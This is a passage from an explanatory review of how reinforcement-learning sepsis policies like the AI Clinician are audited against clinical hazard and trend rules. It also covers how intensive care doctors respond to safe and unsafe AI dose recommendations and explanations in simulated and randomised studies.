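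Polenciuc tested how one tree design responded to different requests on a simulated hopping robot. In one run, lowering the request from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 114 to 59, although the tree was unchanged. In another run, the same reduction raised the score from 89 to 98. The robot could move differently from the same position depending on the request entered at the start. To explain a movement, an auditor would have to reconstruct all the rewards up to that point.

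These trees could have up to 30 levels and any number of leaves, so small trees may not be as erratic. The combined trees were also sensitive to the requested reward, though in a more regular way. None of the medical policies above uses a requested reward. A hospital offered a policy that does should ask who sets the requested reward and how a slight change in it affects the doses.

Even a small tree with familiar inputs explains only part of a recommendation. Rudin notes that explanations of this kind describe how a model works, not how the world works. A doctor can see from a path through the tree which findings led to the dose, and a nurse can measure them again, but the path doesn't give a mechanism or an expected effect. Zhang and colleagues come closest to giving the effect, because their charts show how blood pressure and other measurements usually changed after each treatment in each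 region. A doctor could compare these changes with what happens to the patient over the next few hours, but with care, since the recorded changes also reflect which patients the doctors chose to treat.

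## Testing a policy's behaviour against clinical rules and known hazards

An auditor can test a policy without understanding how it works or estimating how many patients would survive under it. The policy recommends a dose for any patient data entered, so the auditor can collect thousands of recommendations and compare them with what experts consider safe.

The experts first write down rules. A hazard rule forbids a combination of patient and dose, such as the maximum vasopressor dose for someone whose blood pressure is already high. The auditor runs the policy on real charts and counts the violations. A trend rule specifies how the dose should move as a measurement changes, for example that support shouldn't decrease as a patient gets sicker. To test it, the auditor changes a measurement in a chart and runs the policy again. Counterfactual explanations also change a measurement, but here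 the experts decide beforehand which result counts as a failure.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues tested the AI Clinician against four hazard rules in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). The team included some of the system's developers, so the audit was not fully independent. Two team members explain in a University of York blog post, *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), that nothing in the program prevented it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The team's doctors therefore defined extreme cases of giving too little or too much of each drug.

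Two of the rules use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures are in mm Hg.

| Hazard | Patient | Dose | Decisions about such patients | Share where doctors gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
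| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Over 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Over 240 ml of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

The team applied these rules to 984,269 decision points in the Boston data. Doctors don't agree on what counts as low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the counts with a range of thresholds. The policy chose hazardous doses less often than the doctors for A, B and D, and the difference for C was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

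In total, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the policy made 20,079, or about 7% fewer. (The doctors' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, so either some decisions fall under two hazards or one of the figures is wrong.)

Doctors broke rule A more than half the time, so breaking it may not always be a mistake. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. They may have decided that these patients were well enough to tolerate it. Doctors also sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high on purpose, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The team tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn, but some probably remained. Counting such cases as errors makes the doctors look more dangerous than they were and the policy look better by comparison.

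### Retraining with a penalty

The team then changed the reward to subtract 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the hazards, and trained a new policy. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors, and recommended low vasopressor doses more often.

That is still 1.9% of all decisions. Zhao warns that a penalty discourages a dose but doesn't forbid it. If the new policy kept the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups, it also couldn't tell apart two patients in the same group whose pressures were 50 and 60. A separate program could check the actual pressure and block every hazardous dose, but someone would have to decide what to recommend instead and how to handle the exceptions.

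Festor and colleagues conclude that the penalty improved safety without much loss of performance. They estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the new one and 0 for the doctors. These values are hard to believe, because on the original scale from −100 to +100 they would mean that almost everyone survives under the original policy and that half the doctors' patients died. Komorowski and colleagues, in their 2019 reply to critics, gave the mortality in their data as 22.5%. The hazard counts are more useful, because anyone with the policy and the charts can repeat them.

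Even so, the new policy had trained on the same four rules, and the team counted its violations in the training data. The rules are also easy to satisfy. A policy that gave every patient 100 ml of fluid an hour and a low dose of vasopressor would never break them, although many patients need neither. An auditor could include a policy like this as a control, to judge how informative a low violation count is.

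### From hazards to a safety case

The hazard counts are meant to become evidence in a safety case. Festor and colleagues followed *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a six-stage method for building a safety case alongside the software. For hazard A, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Untreated low blood pressure can lead to organ failure and death.
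2. The policy should therefore not recommend almost no treatment when mean arterial pressure is below 55.
3. The original policy did this less often than doctors.
4. Developers added a penalty of 30 points, and the new policy did it less often still.
5. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low pressure, so some doubt remains.

An auditor can challenge each step separately, for instance by asking for the counts at a threshold of 60. Under AMLAS, developers may have to revisit the training, the data or the safety requirements after a failed test. Festor and colleagues did not carry out the parts of AMLAS that cover data management and testing in use, so their work supplies only part of a safety case.

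*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using a simulated delivery vehicle. The reward complicates this because it affects where the vehicle explores and therefore which data it collects. A hospital that trains a policy on old charts avoids this problem, but it can't use the policy to collect more examples of a hazard that is rare in the charts.

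### The dispute over blood pressure

Three years before the hazard study, Jeter and colleagues applied a similar but less formal rule to their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. They criticised it for leaving one patient's blood pressure below 65 untreated for much of a 15-hour period.

The developers objected that this was a different model, but the later hazard counts suggest that the original policy had the same fault. That policy made 20,079 hazardous decisions in total. Since it did better than the doctors on B and D, and C could apply to at most 661 decisions, it must have broken rule A at least 12,900 times, recommending almost no treatment in at least 44% of cases where the pressure was below 55. The doctors did so even more often, and the policy had learned from their records.

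Jeter and colleagues also worried that the AI Clinician would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, which they said everyone would consider harmful. They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor and so didn't need the program's help. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this criticism treats the doctors' decisions as the gold standard. They argued that a low dose might spare a patient too much fluid. Most of the doses that the AI Clinician recommended were below 0.22 µg per kg per minute. Komorowski and colleagues also cited a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often than usual care.

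A rule against vasopressors at normal pressure would flag this advice whether the policy had found a better treatment or had been misled by four-hour averages. The trial by Peake and colleagues doesn't settle which of these happened, because all its patients already had septic shock. An auditor should therefore treat a violation of this rule as a reason to ask for evidence, not as proof of a dangerous policy.

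The blood pressure thresholds of 55 and 95 that Festor and colleagues chose give a policy more room for new strategies, but would also let it leave a patient at 60 all day, which most doctors would want to know about. Habli and colleagues note that a single blood pressure target for all sepsis patients looks increasingly inappropriate, so no fixed threshold will suit everyone.

The critics also challenged a result in the original AI Clinician study, where giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. The developers replied that this score came only from patients who had received no drugs, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The higher doses show that it was not simply withholding treatment, but its score could still be biased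 in other ways.

### Less treatment as lactate rises

A dose can stay within safe limits and still change in the wrong direction. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, propose three trend tests, together called the Counterfactual Clinical Audit. The paper was on the programme of a medical informatics symposium in November 2026.

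They compared two neural networks trained on the Boston sepsis data. MedDT learned to imitate the doctors' doses, using the previous 24 hours of measurements and treatments as input. HCT-RL was given the measurements but not the earlier doses, and combined imitation with conservative Q-learning. MedDT looked better on the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' (a mean squared error of 0.0098, against 0.0742), and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3, against 63.4).

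| What the test changes | What should happen | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function | Doses barely change | Sensitivity of 0.060 | Sensitivity of 0.032 |
| Sets lactate to 15 levels, from very low to very high | Doses rise | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose by about 10% |
| Lowers blood pressure, either alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | Vasopressor rises faster when everything gets worse | Rose about equally fast | Rose faster |

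The creatinine test is the least convincing. Ren and Liao treat creatinine as irrelevant to these doses, but it rises when the kidneys fail and is part of the SOFA score, so a doctor might reasonably consider it when choosing a dose.

They describe the lactate result as a fall in vasopressor dose, but the test measured fluids and vasopressors together, as the square root of the sum of their squared doses. Suppose that, on the model's scale, a policy reduces fluid from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises vasopressor from 0.2 to 0.35 as lactate rises. The combined measure then falls 14%, from 1.02 to 0.87. The policy would fail the test for replacing some fluid with vasopressor, a change many doctors would consider defensible.

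The blood pressure test measured only vasopressor. When Ren and Liao ran it on the newer Boston database without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for a fall in blood pressure with worsening heart rate and lactate than for a fall in blood pressure alone. This is the clearer evidence of a dangerous response. However, the lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each model, so they might change with a different random seed.

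### How a model can learn from withdrawn treatment

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to patients whose treatment was being withdrawn. When a patient is dying and the family and doctors agree on comfort care, the doctors stop the vasopressor even though lactate is high. The data don't record that agreement. In an invented example with 100 patients at each lactate level, the effect looks like this:

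| | Lactate of 4 | Lactate of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on full treatment | 95 | 70 |
| Their average vasopressor dose | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Patients on comfort care, with no vasopressor | 5 | 30 |
| Average dose for all 100 patients | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Among patients on full treatment, doctors gave more vasopressor at the higher lactate level. But the average dose across all patients fell, so a model that imitates the average will recommend less. Ren and Liao call this toxic mimicry. The recommendation is wrong for any patient still on full treatment, even though it accurately reflects the records.

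This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody labelled which patients were on comfort care. Ren and Liao also say they followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, which is meant to exclude the clearest cases. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes that procedure as excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. It would not exclude a patient whose doctors had agreed never to start vasopressors. A researcher could test the explanation by having doctors identify comfort-care patients from the written notes, retraining MedDT without them, and checking whether its doses still fell.

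The test itself may have contributed to the result. It raised lactate throughout the 24 hours but left the earlier doses unchanged. MedDT's input therefore described patients with very high lactate whose doctors had hardly responded, which is also how comfort care appears in the records. HCT-RL couldn't confuse the two in this way because its input didn't include the earlier doses.

### Testing one patient with rising lactate

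Suppose an auditor tests the rule that the recommended vasopressor dose must not fall if lactate rises and nothing else improves. The auditor takes the chart of a patient in septic shock whose lactate stayed at 2 mmol per litre for 24 hours, edits it so that lactate rises from 2 to 7 in steps of 1 per four-hour window, and runs the policy on several versions of the chart. The results here are invented.

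| Version of the chart | Lactate | Bicarbonate | Earlier vasopressor doses | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 2 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lactate changed | 2 to 7 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Bicarbonate changed too | 2 to 7 | 24 to 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Earlier doses changed too | 2 to 7 | 24 to 20 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.30 |

In the second version, the policy breaks the rule, but for a patient who is unlikely to exist, because lactic acid uses up bicarbonate and so bicarbonate normally falls as lactate rises. The developers could fairly object that nobody knows what the policy should do with such a chart.

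The third version corrects the blood chemistry, and the policy still recommends a lower dose. The recommendation rises only when the earlier doses are also raised, as they probably would have been under attentive doctors. The policy apparently treats low earlier doses as a sign that the patient needs less. This would be a serious fault in practice, because patients whose doctors have been slow to notice a deterioration most need good advice.

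A real audit would repeat this for many patients, report each drug separately, and use only values that patients can have. Ren and Liao set lactate at levels from two standard deviations below the average to five above, and measured all the percentage changes from the lowest level. If the average were 2.5 mmol per litre and the standard deviation 2, that lowest level would be −1.5, which is impossible. They acknowledge that their tests assume one measurement can change independently of the others.

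The auditor could avoid testing the policy on impossible patients by comparing real ones who are similar except for their lactate. But real patients always differ in other ways too, and one of those differences might explain the difference in dose.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A policy can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. Festor and colleagues name several hazards they didn't cover, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. The choice of hazards also varied within the project. The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, describes five unsafe scenarios, one more than the published study.

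Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, earlier focused on a different hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose. They looked for hazards by mapping how doctors would use the policy at each stage of treatment. None of the four rules for the AI Clinician can detect a sudden change, because each rule applies to one decision at a time. For a patient with a pressure of 70, a policy could switch between no vasopressor and 0.6 µg per kg per minute every four hours without breaking any of the rules.

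Doctors can also look for unlisted hazards by reading cases where a policy recommends unusual treatment. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician using its published code and 20,090 admissions, then searched for states where it recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave. In one such state, which occurred 632 times, doctors most often gave about 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and 0.13 µg per kg per minute of vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

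The researchers read the notes of one patient in this state. She was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid that scans had shown in her lungs. The policy would have restarted both fluids and vasopressors. The researchers also simulated what would happen next, using the AI Clinician's model of how patients respond to treatment. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch them first.

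None of the four hazard rules would have flagged this recommendation. The fluid rate is 212 ml an hour, just under rule D's limit of 240, and the vasopressor dose is far below rule B's limit. Now that someone has read the case, doctors could write a rule against giving large amounts of fluid to patients who are receiving drugs to remove it, and an auditor could check every chart for violations.

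## What doctors do with recommendations and explanations

The researchers who found the dangerous advice for the woman recovering from bypass surgery had time to read her notes. If a hospital used that policy, a doctor would have to notice the danger within minutes. Many researchers hope explanations will help, because a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommended dose may be able to tell when those reasons are bad.

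Experiments on how doctors use recommendations and explanations measure four things. Trust is what doctors say about a system, including how useful they find it. Agreement is how far their decisions follow its advice. Decision quality is how good those decisions are, which in sepsis usually means how good other experts think they are. Patient outcome is whether patients do better. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. For example, a persuasive explanation of a wrong dose would increase trust and agreement but make the decision worse.

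### Advice with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The doctors read patients' charts, taken from the AI Clinician's training data, on a computer. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For some patients they saw only the chart. For others they also saw what other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with an explanation. The table compares the prescriptions doctors made with this extra information to those made from the chart alone.

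| Added information | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences were statistically significant for the AI Clinician but not for other doctors' doses. Every figure counts a change in either direction as positive, so chance differences between doctors contribute to each one.

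Adding the explanation to the recommended doses had no further measurable effect. The explanation was weak because it listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to their group's average. From this list, a doctor can see why the patient is typical of the group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

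This experiment measured trust and agreement. It couldn't measure decision quality because nobody knows which doses were right, so it provides limited evidence about whether doctors catch bad advice. An ideal explanation would make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, so on average it might influence them no more than a recommended dose shown without an explanation.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

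To find out how doctors respond to bad advice, the same group built a simulated intensive care ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and chose doses for them. A large screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses.

The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each doctor got four safe ones and two unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones called for far too much or too little of a drug. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

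Four explanations appeared beside every recommendation:

- how much better its Q-value was than those of other doses, in words;
- the predicted change in short-term mortality;
- the five most important measurements;
- the three training records that had influenced the advice most.

The 38 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of fixations, or moments when a person's gaze rests on one place. The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation. Doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but this difference was not significant.

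The doctors therefore noticed that something was wrong, but there is no good evidence that they consulted the explanations to find out what. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A more serious problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, even though the recommended doses were very different. Even a careful reader would have had little help from them in judging whether the advice was safe.

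Nagendran and colleagues suggest a better study design with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor explanation or no explanation. They also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

### How often doctors stopped unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports 228 decisions made by all 38 doctors. After seeing each recommendation, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the dose automatically. They said they would for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

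Both figures matter, because a doctor who stopped every dose would catch all the unsafe ones but make the system useless. The doctors would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses and blocked about 44 of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Asking is sensible, and a senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but the 29% for safe advice doesn't include such requests, so the 92% and 29% aren't comparable.

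Doctors who reject a recommendation can still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Influence is the change in a doctor's dose divided by the gap between the doctor's first choice and the recommendation. If a doctor first chooses 0.10 µg of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08 / 0.40, or 0.2. The team found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' first choices. Some doctors may therefore have rejected a dangerous dose but still moved part of the way towards it.

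In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, but it shows that a colleague who believes in the system can overturn a doctor's judgement.

### When wrong advice looks plausible

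The unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme by design. The doctors also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients. These conditions probably made bad advice easier to catch than it would be in practice.

Doctors do much worse when a wrong suggestion is believable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

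This is over-reliance, which means following advice that one's own judgement would have rejected. The bad advice for the bypass patient resembled these mammograms more than the simulated ward, because her fluid and vasopressor doses were both within the limits of the hazard rules. To recognize the bad advice, a doctor would have needed to connect those doses with the fluid in her lungs.

Some evidence from medical imaging suggests that the right kind of explanation can help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found the most consistent benefits for explanations based on examples or contrasts. Accuracy improved in one study when ten participants saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and in another when 16 participants saw similar past cases. Both studies are small, and they concern diagnoses, which are easier to check than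 treatments.

### Accepting part of the advice

The experiments so far treat advice mainly as something a doctor follows or rejects. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied the responses in between. They retrained the AI Clinician on newer data from the Boston hospital and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not doctors but make treatment decisions. The team chose moments when the system disagreed with what most doctors had done.

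Each clinician treated one patient without advice and a second with the recommended doses written out in words. For the third patient, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had determined the patient's group. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, with the system's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it.

Clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the explanation chart than when they saw the words alone. But their decisions matched the system's advice on both drugs about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the increase in ratings.

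From the recordings, the team identified four ways of using the advice:

| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision as if the advice weren't there |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

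One negotiator, advised to give fluid and a vasopressor together, would have started with fluid and added the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. Others accepted the recommended drug but not the recommended amount. Seniority didn't seem to explain how clinicians responded to the recommendations, and both clinicians in the trusting group were senior doctors.

The recordings also show how an explanation can mislead a careful reader. One clinician saw a low level of urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, on the explanation chart and took it as a reason for the recommended treatment. The clinician couldn't see why low urea would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. But the chart showed only why the program had put the patient in a particular group, not why that group should get fluids.

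Many of the doctors' objections were to how the developers had defined the problem. One doctor described a dose of 75 ml over four hours, one of the system's standard levels, as "like sprinkling water on her". Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven of the 24 wanted more information from the bedside, such as a leg raise or an ultrasound scan, before they decided. Seeking more information is a good response to uncertain advice, but it was not among the actions the system could recommend.

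It is unclear whether the advice improved decisions. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the majority of senior doctors 63% of the time without advice and 50% with it. The drop may not mean the advice did harm, because the team worked out the majority from senior doctors' decisions without advice, so those decisions were bound to match it more often. The majority could also have been wrong.

### Information that makes a doctor think again

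In a later study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the same group (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) examined which pieces of information change a doctor's thinking. They first followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complex patients. Each doctor had computer help with three of the patients. The displays combined eight kinds of information, called reasoning cues, such as a risk score, an unusual feature of the patient, or how often other doctors had chosen a treatment.

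For each patient, this system found the 100 most similar cases in the records and summarised their treatments and outcomes. It didn't use reinforcement learning.

Merely mentioning a treatment made doctors much more likely to consider it. One patient had received a lot of fluid and needed more and more oxygen. Of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned drugs to remove fluid, 12 considered them, and nine of those decided to give them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them.

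Doctors also seem to gain more from seeing a patient's unusual features than from seeing typical ones. One display showed that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had found no significant problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent extra time on the conflict, concluded that the disease had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. The researchers saw no effect from a list of the features that the patient shared with similar cases. That list was much like the explanation that the AI Clinician's doctors received in 2023.

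A surprising cue could also lead doctors to invent a justification. One doctor saw that similar patients had done best when their doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors, although this patient's blood pressure was low. The doctor reasoned that a sedative might be causing the low pressure, and planned to give some fluid and then stop treatment if the patient improved. The doctor may have been right, but the pattern may also have come from hidden confounding. Doctors often stop these treatments when patients are already recovering, so the records would link stopping to better outcomes even if it did no good.

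Sivaraman and colleagues identified eleven such patterns of influence, including adaptation, in which a doctor changes a recommended plan to suit the patient or the doctor's own way of working. They did not measure whether any of the patterns led to better decisions.

### A randomised experiment with imperfect advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) did measure decision quality. The study used the same kind of system, which looks up 100 similar cases, calculates the share of patients who died in hospital after each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest share. The system has no Q-values and doesn't plan later treatment, so the experiment is evidence about how doctors use computer advice in general, not about a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

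On old records from 6,928 patients outside its training data, the system's advice scored an estimated 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions, using weighted importance sampling and a scale where survival is worth +15 and death −15. Ignoring discounting, if that gain came entirely from survival, it would mean about ten more survivors per 100 patients, which is hard to believe. For patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the advice scored an estimated 2.98 points lower than the doctors' decisions, with an interval that included zero. The system's advantage was significantly smaller in these patients than in the rest.

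The team then tested doctors on six such complex cases. For each case, five experienced specialists rated 14 to 16 possible treatments from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the system's advice. A doctor's choice counted as optimal if it was among the one to four treatments with the highest rating for that case.

The participants were 228 American critical care physicians, mostly at university hospitals, and 92% had worked in intensive care for at least five years. The team randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician decided four to six cases, one of which, chosen at random, came without advice. The median decision took 106 seconds.

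| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). They also did better than physicians given no advice, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any of the three formats is better than no advice.

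The team originally planned to compare the full ratings from 1 to 7 but switched to the share of optimal choices, which is easier to interpret. The planned analysis, reported in the supplement, gives weaker results. A single recommendation had a barely significant advantage over advice on options to avoid (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049) and a small, uncertain advantage over no advice (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67).

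The ratings also limit what "optimal" can mean. The specialists on the panel initially disagreed so much about 28 of the 88 treatments that they had to discuss them. If the system had found a treatment better than any the specialists would choose, they would probably have rated it as poor. This kind of experiment can therefore test whether doctors resist advice that their colleagues consider bad, but not whether they recognise advice that is better than current practice.

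### How physicians adapted poor advice

The single recommendation was optimal only about a third of the time, yet physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment more than half the time. To find out how, the team placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids and fluid-removing drugs on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A neighbouring plan differs from the recommended one by a single step on only one axis. For example, if the system recommends no fluid and no vasopressor, no fluid and one vasopressor is a neighbouring plan.

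| Physician's choice | Without advice | With a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| A neighbouring plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| A neighbouring plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Fewer physicians chose a neighbouring plan when the advice was good, and more did when it was poor, although the increase was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). The difference between the two shifts was highly significant. Physicians often accepted the advice on fluids but changed the vasopressor.

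One patient arrived from the emergency department with a kidney infection and low blood pressure. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a similar plan that made the vasopressor depend on how she responded to fluid. The system could not have recommended that plan, because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

Physicians also over-relied on the advice. Recommending a plan made more of them choose exactly that plan, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When physicians were shown poor options to consider, the share choosing one of them rose from 1.8% without advice to 17.8%. When a good treatment was wrongly listed as one to avoid, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

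Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation prompts physicians to reconsider the patient when it conflicts with their own plan. Some physicians' comments support this. One physician wrote of feeling that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians given several options more often complained that the suggestions contradicted each other.

The benefit may also depend on the cases. When the advice was poor, plans next to the recommended one on the grid were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so a physician who moved part of the way towards the advice would often have reached the best treatment. If the best treatment had been on the other side of the grid, moving towards the advice would have made the decision worse. Adaptation is a promising explanation, but it needs testing on other patients because there were only six cases and the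 team added the analysis after collecting the data.

The experiment compared formats of advice and didn't test explanations. The physicians knew only that the recommendation was based on deaths among 100 similar patients. In their comments, 23 of them asked for a causal explanation of the advice, one of the most common requests. The system couldn't have given one, because it only compares death rates and has no information about why doctors chose each treatment.

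### Trust, agreement and good decisions

Doctors' ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how they use them. In the 2023 experiment with 86 doctors, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. In the simulated ward, the ratings also didn't correlate with how much doctors looked at the explanations.

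People may also accept advice they don't trust much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A hospital that surveyed its staff only about trust would have concluded that they could tell good advice from bad.

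The main studies measured the following:

| Study | Trust | Agreement | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | Ratings of usefulness | Change in dose | Not measured |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | Ratings of usefulness, compared with gaze | Change in dose | Not measured |
| Festor and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement and confidence ratings | Change in dose | Whether doctors stopped doses defined as unsafe |
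| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2023 | Ratings of usefulness and confidence | Match with the advice, in full or in part | Only a comparison with the majority |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, reasoning cues | Interviews | Influence on spoken reasoning | Not measured |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, randomised experiment | Ratings of usability | Same, neighbouring or other plan | Ratings by five specialists |

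*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three measures, it is hard to tell whether a system failed because its advice was bad, because doctors ignored good advice, or because they followed the wrong parts of it.

None of the studies in the table measured patient outcomes, since the patients were either simulated or taken from old records. A trial on real patients could measure them, but its results would be harder to interpret because doctors adapt recommendations. Suppose a policy recommends fluid and a vasopressor now, and the doctor gives the fluid, checks the patient after an hour and then starts the vasopressor at half the dose. The researchers would need to decide before the trial whether this counts as following the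 policy.

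## When regulators ask for reasons, and when trial evidence can replace them

A hospital might reasonably use a policy that nobody can explain if a randomised trial had shown that it saves lives. Some philosophers and doctors think trial evidence is the right standard for medical AI, and that also requiring explanations would keep useful systems from patients. Their opponents reply that doctors can't learn from a trial whether the advice is right for a particular patient.

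### The case for trials over explanations

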